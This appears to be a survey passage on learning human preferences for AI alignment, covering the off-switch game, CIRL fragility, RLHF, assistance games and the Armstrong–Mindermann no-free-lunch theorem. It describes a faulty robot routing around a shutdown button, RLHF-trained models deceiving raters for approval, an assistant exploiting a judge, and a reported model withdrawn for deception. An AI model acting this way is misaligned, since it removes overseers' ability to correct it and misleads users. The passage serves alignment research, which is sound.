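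Forcing the robot to obey the shutdown order restores a positive result of 0.9, but the faulty robot will take a route where nobody can press the button if one exists. Rewarding shutdown makes correctly programmed robots shut down as well as faulty ones. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected works only if avoiding the button brings no extra benefit, and in Carey's example a benefit of 0.01 is enough to make this fail. He concluded that shutdown should depend on a weaker assumption than a correct prior and reward model, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified.

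Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that infer their owner's preferences from orders and may then disobey. Such a robot can serve its owner better than a blindly obedient one, but a wrong model easily makes it less obedient and less useful. They recommended giving the robot a more complex model than seems necessary, because a robot whose model has extra features errs towards obedience and still does better than one that obeys blindly.

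*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* showed that small changes can remove the incentive to defer if the game has several rounds, the human is not rational or asking reduces the payoff. In the 99% example, asking is no longer worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by 0.2. The post also suggested, however, that near-deference might still protect people from the worst outcomes. This is plausible where the robot recognises the danger. If the 1% risk were a loss of 10,000 rather than 10, acting would be worth about −90, and asking would be well worth the 0.2 reduction. Near-deference would not help with Carey's sign error, because the robot would not recognise the danger. In the discussion of that post, one reply to Carey was that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, so his result was no reason to abandon CIRL. That's fair, but the same reply grants that some methods are more fragile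 than others, and an off switch is meant for cases where someone has made a mistake.

### Learning from human feedback

The language-model industry adopted a different relative of IRL, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses from a model, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score each response, usually on the assumption that people's choices are Boltzmann-rational. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Like IRL, RLHF infers a reward from human choices, but the choices are judgements of the model's output.

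*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives the model the wrong incentives. The model is rewarded for winning a person's approval, so it can gain reward by deceiving that person. Because the training rates single responses, the model also has little reason to ask a question now in order to help more later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, which deception doesn't change. However, someone has to supply that goal during training, along with a simulated human who pursues it.

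Researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex problems because planning under so much uncertainty seemed impossible and the games needed an accurate model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to address both problems with a deep neural network. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plan. More than $10^{400}$ houses are possible, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most guesses about where to put a block were wrong and lost reward. Their method, AssistanceZero, instead trains the network to predict both the plan and the player's next action, then uses the predictions to search for useful moves.

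In a study with 16 people, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With the assistant, they also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. When a player removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others like it. Simulated humans that approximately maximised reward during training built much faster than real people, predicted real people's actions poorly, and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants were trained with simulated humans that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

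The experiment shows that a deep network can represent uncertainty about a very large set of goals. It doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the comparison didn't include a full RLHF system. Laidlaw and colleagues thought RLHF was too hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. For language models, they propose treating messages as actions, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. That would remove the reward for fooling the user, but the assistant might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead.

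### New results in 2026

Two papers from July 2026 address the difficulty of solving these games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again with Russell, studied a human and an assistant who play many rounds and must develop a shared code. They gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. Over $T$ rounds, the pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ and so becomes negligible per round as $T$ increases. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

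The guarantee requires a cooperative human who follows one of the algorithms. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas IRL has to infer the reward. The person's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does. Russell lists preference change caused by the machine as an open problem, since it might be easier for a machine to change people's preferences than to satisfy them.

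Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games in which a single human action can reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. To make an L, the next block can go on top or at the side. To make the other shape, it has to go at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL thinks that someone who wants an L is equally likely to choose either position. If its prior probability for the other shape is $b$, then after seeing a block at the side it becomes

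$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$ the result is only a third, so the robot builds an L, and the person has no move that would stop it. Assuming people are more rational doesn't help, because the formula already treats them as perfectly rational. The ambiguity goes away if the robot expects to be taught. Someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top to make the goal clear, so a block at the side must mean the person wants the other shape.

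Earlier critics worried that such a robot depends too much on people actually behaving as teachers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over it. But the critics' worry remains in some cases. If a person wants an L and puts the block at the side out of habit, the robot will build the wrong shape, while the ordinary IRL robot in this example would have built the right one.

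### Russell on perfect alignment

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview from 7 October, he said that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He thinks the term has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run, and called for compulsory state certification before release, as with passenger aircraft.

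These remarks are consistent with the second of Russell's three principles. A machine with a supposedly perfect copy of human preferences would be another standard-model machine, with a fixed objective and no reason to check it. Russell had earlier made a related complaint to Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, that an essay of his gave a strawman picture of alignment. Gardels relayed the objection in *Human-Compatible AI*, under a line warning that "putting values" in machines is risky. But Russell's remarks here are less hopeful than the 2016 CIRL paper, which ended by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". If convergence can't be complete, the machine's remaining uncertainty has to cover the things it has got wrong. Carey's robot didn't meet this condition, because its uncertainty about θ did not extend to the sign in its own formula.

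## Irrational people and the no-free-lunch theorem

A wrong formula for how people choose can mislead a machine just as Carey's sign error did, and the usual formulas are wrong about real people. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make the right choice more often than any given mistake. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit smokes on nine days out of ten. With β = 1, the formula implies that smoking is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more to the smoker than not smoking. Observing the same behaviour for another year would only make the machine more certain of this estimate.

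*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a smoker like this to show that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still misjudge what they value. The paper's remedy is to infer the person's biases and false beliefs together with their preferences.

The main bias they studied was hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and prefer the $100, which someone with an ordinary discount factor would never do.

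Evans and colleagues simulated people walking to lunch. A "naive" agent sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" agent expects the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts on two trips out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. A model that assumes agents never give in to temptation infers that this agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that allows for temptation gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the test shows only that people also found the case close.

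This approach works only for biases that somebody has thought to include, and assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

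### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2015 whether more data would solve the problem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine only had to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wanted. Christiano thought nobody knew how to do even this.

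A perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano called this model of errors "the main affair". A machine can't learn it just by improving its predictions, because mistakes and deliberate choices are equally good data for prediction. He accepted that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

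### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. Like Christiano, they assume the machine knows the person's policy π perfectly, and they add the assumption that it knows the environment perfectly too.

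They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and the planner $p$ is the map from a reward function to a policy, including all of the person's biases. A pair is compatible with the observed behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function $R$, some planner produces π from $R$. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a method can't succeed without assumptions.

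Since a reward function $R$ and its negative $-R$ can both fit a person's behaviour, the machine can't rule out a regret of at least half the maximum possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. To see why it holds, let $M$ be the largest regret possible under any reward function, and let $R$ be a reward function for which the values of the best and worst policies, $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$, differ by $M$. Suppose the machine follows a policy with value $V$ under $R$. If $R$ is the true reward, its regret is $V_{\max} - V$. If the true reward is $-R$, the worst policy becomes the best, and the regret is $V - V_{\min}$. These add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more.

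A woman likes chocolate and walks to a shop every evening to buy some. On Sundays she forgets that the shop is shut and comes home with nothing. The first row of the table gives the sensible explanation of her behaviour, and the other four explanations come from Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible but forgetful | Chocolate is good | Remind her about Sundays |
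| Indifferent: the same behaviour for any reward | Zero everywhere | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her routine as it is, including the Sunday walk |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing any of it |
| The sensible planner reversed, $-p$ | Chocolate is bad, $-R$ | Keep chocolate away from her |

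The reversed planner $-p$ treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative, so applying $-p$ to $-R$ gives the original behaviour. On this reading, she hates chocolate, and Sunday is the only day she gets what she wants.

All five pairs make the same predictions. Changing the environment helped with Amin and Singh's perfectly rational agent, but it may not help here, because a suitable planner can account for whatever she does.

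### Why simplicity doesn't help

Four of these explanations seem absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity $K$ of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Take any compatible pair. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. Another turns the policy into the indifferent planner with zero reward, written $(p_\pi, 0)$. So for every compatible pair,

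$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The indifferent pair is therefore within $c$ of the simplest explanation there is, and the same argument covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, so $(-p, -R)$ is about as simple as $(p, R)$.

These results hold in any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express such instructions briefly. Someone could design a language that gives the true pair the shortest description, but only by already knowing the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

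Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A true account of someone's biases would have to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has found a simple rule for separating values from mistakes, although this is only weak evidence that none exists.

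If they are right, a preference for simplicity does harm. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program length would make a true pair with 100 extra bits about $10^{30}$ times less likely than a degenerate one. If they are wrong, the true pair is only as likely as the others, and a machine still can't use simplicity to work out whether the woman loves chocolate or hates it.

### Normative assumptions

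A machine therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One example is that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This rules out the reversed planner but not the greedy one.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result with David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. The comparison is a little loose, because whether someone wants chocolate seems to be a fact about them. It fits the smoker who wants to quit better. Somebody has to decide whether the wish to quit or the wish for a cigarette counts as the smoker's real preference, and it is hard to see how a record of their smoking could settle that.

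The choice of planner also affects what a machine treats as manipulation. A machine that assumes people are rational will conclude that they wanted a product even if an advert pushed them into buying it. With a better planner, the machine would treat the purchase as a mistake caused by the advert. But it may then have a reason to take decisions away from people, since doing so can increase an irrational person's reward.

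### Can the assumptions be weak?

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious objection to the theorem, that people work out one another's aims every day, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Evans and colleagues relied on these assumptions when they used human judgements to check their model. The assumptions clearly exist, but nobody has written them all down, and they vary somewhat between cultures.

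A machine may not need a full set of assumptions about how people plan. Shah and colleagues tested how much it could learn from a few weak ones. They simulated 12 demonstrators in 14 × 14 mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One type of demonstrator planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, planned around it, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type had a second version with Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, assuming that the demonstrator planned the same way in every maze.

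This assumption still permits the reversed planner, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the network was first trained on 7,000 examples with known true rewards, then inferred the reward in 1,000 more. In the other, it was given no true rewards from the demonstrators, but started as a near-optimal planner and adjusted from there. The table compares both versions with networks that had a fixed model of the demonstrator, and with one that learned the planner and reward together from scratch.

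| Method | Share of possible reward, average | Actions predicted in new mazes, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learn from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn from a near-optimal start | 86% | 64% |
| Learn from scratch | 3% | 72% |

Both weak assumptions worked better on average than either fixed model. The last row illustrates the theorem. The method without a normative assumption predicted actions best for every demonstrator, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

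Shah and colleagues were less encouraged than the table suggests, because neural networks plan imprecisely. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward and the learned planners about 87%. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, but with a Boltzmann-noisy demonstrator the exact planner recovered only 9%, and it averaged 72% over all 12 demonstrators. A bigger limitation is that the demonstrators were programs. Real people may well have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that both successful methods shared.

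Another possibility is to use evidence other than choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob acts as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and be judging by the cards, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and be judging by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she had calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

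But that works only if the variable called "cards" represents cards, and the variables in a brain have no labels. Asking Alice runs into a similar problem, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and Christiano's table already includes everything she would say. Her answer is still useful evidence if people usually tell the truth about what they want, but that is another assumption about the planner.

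### What a slightly wrong model costs

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward function. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the error as a distance between two reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

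A wrong value of β is harmless on this measure because it multiplies every reward by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, removes the guarantee of a distance below 0.5.

For example, suppose a traveller can go straight home, which is worth 1, or go through a village, which is worth 0 on both legs. The traveller's discount factor is 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.9 and infers a reward of −180 for reaching the village and 200 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −180 + 0.9 × 200 = 0, so this reward perfectly explains why the traveller goes straight home. With the correct factor of 0.91, the detour is worth 2, and a machine using this reward would send the traveller through the village.

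The extra rewards are a case of potential shaping, which is undetectable as long as the discount factor is right. A mistake about probabilities causes a similar problem. Rewards of 100 and −100 for two equally likely outcomes cancel out, but if the first outcome actually has a 51% chance, the expected reward is 2. People's false beliefs about the world can also create this sort of mismatch.

Small errors in the observed policy also remove the guarantee. An agent that picks A 50.1% of the time and one that picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but under Boltzmann rationality they have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate don't find this case very worrying, because both preferences are very weak. But they proved that the problem remains even when all the rewards considered have a fixed overall size.

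These are worst-case results, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. A learner that preferred small rewards, as Ng and Russell's did, would be unlikely to choose −180 and 200. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such rewards could help, provided that the true reward isn't excluded too. Their paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cites some more encouraging experimental evidence, a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues tested IRL with many models from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better psychological models are therefore useful, even though they can't guarantee a good result.

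### Values without a single scale

Everything so far has assumed that there is a true reward function to find. Christiano suspected that cognitive scientists might eventually reply that the question "wasn't well defined". Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe one way this could be true. A person may judge options on two scales, such as money and time with family, and have no fixed rate of exchange between them. If forced to choose, they settle on a weighting for that occasion, which may be different next time.

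To a learner, this person seems to make random mistakes. Suppose job A beats job B by 3.1 on money and loses by 2.9 on family time, and the person's weight on money varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1. A's average advantage is 0.1, and under Benavoli and colleagues' formula the person chooses A about 57% of the time. If A were better by 0.1 on both scales, its average advantage would be the same, but the person would choose it every time. A Boltzmann model with one reward function and one β can't represent both results. Benavoli and colleagues make the same criticism of RLHF, which usually forces people to pick one of two answers.

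In *The Specification Trap* (2026), Austin Spizzirri makes a more radical objection. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, there are no correct weights for more data to reveal. Spizzirri points out that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but still assume that the person has one.

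Defenders of IRL can answer that a machine need not put everything on one scale. Benavoli and colleagues propose learning several utility functions and letting people say they can't compare two options. In their version of the off-switch game, a robot facing a rational human never does strictly better by avoiding supervision, so the main safety result still holds. Spizzirri replies that the machine must eventually act, and will then have to weight the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. He thinks asking every time is impractical.

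But the machine can go ahead without asking when one option is better on every scale, and ask only when the scales conflict. For the smoker, it could record both the wish to smoke and the wish to quit, and ask before hiding the cigarettes. The smoker might say yes in the morning and no after dinner, though, and somebody would still have to decide which answer counts.
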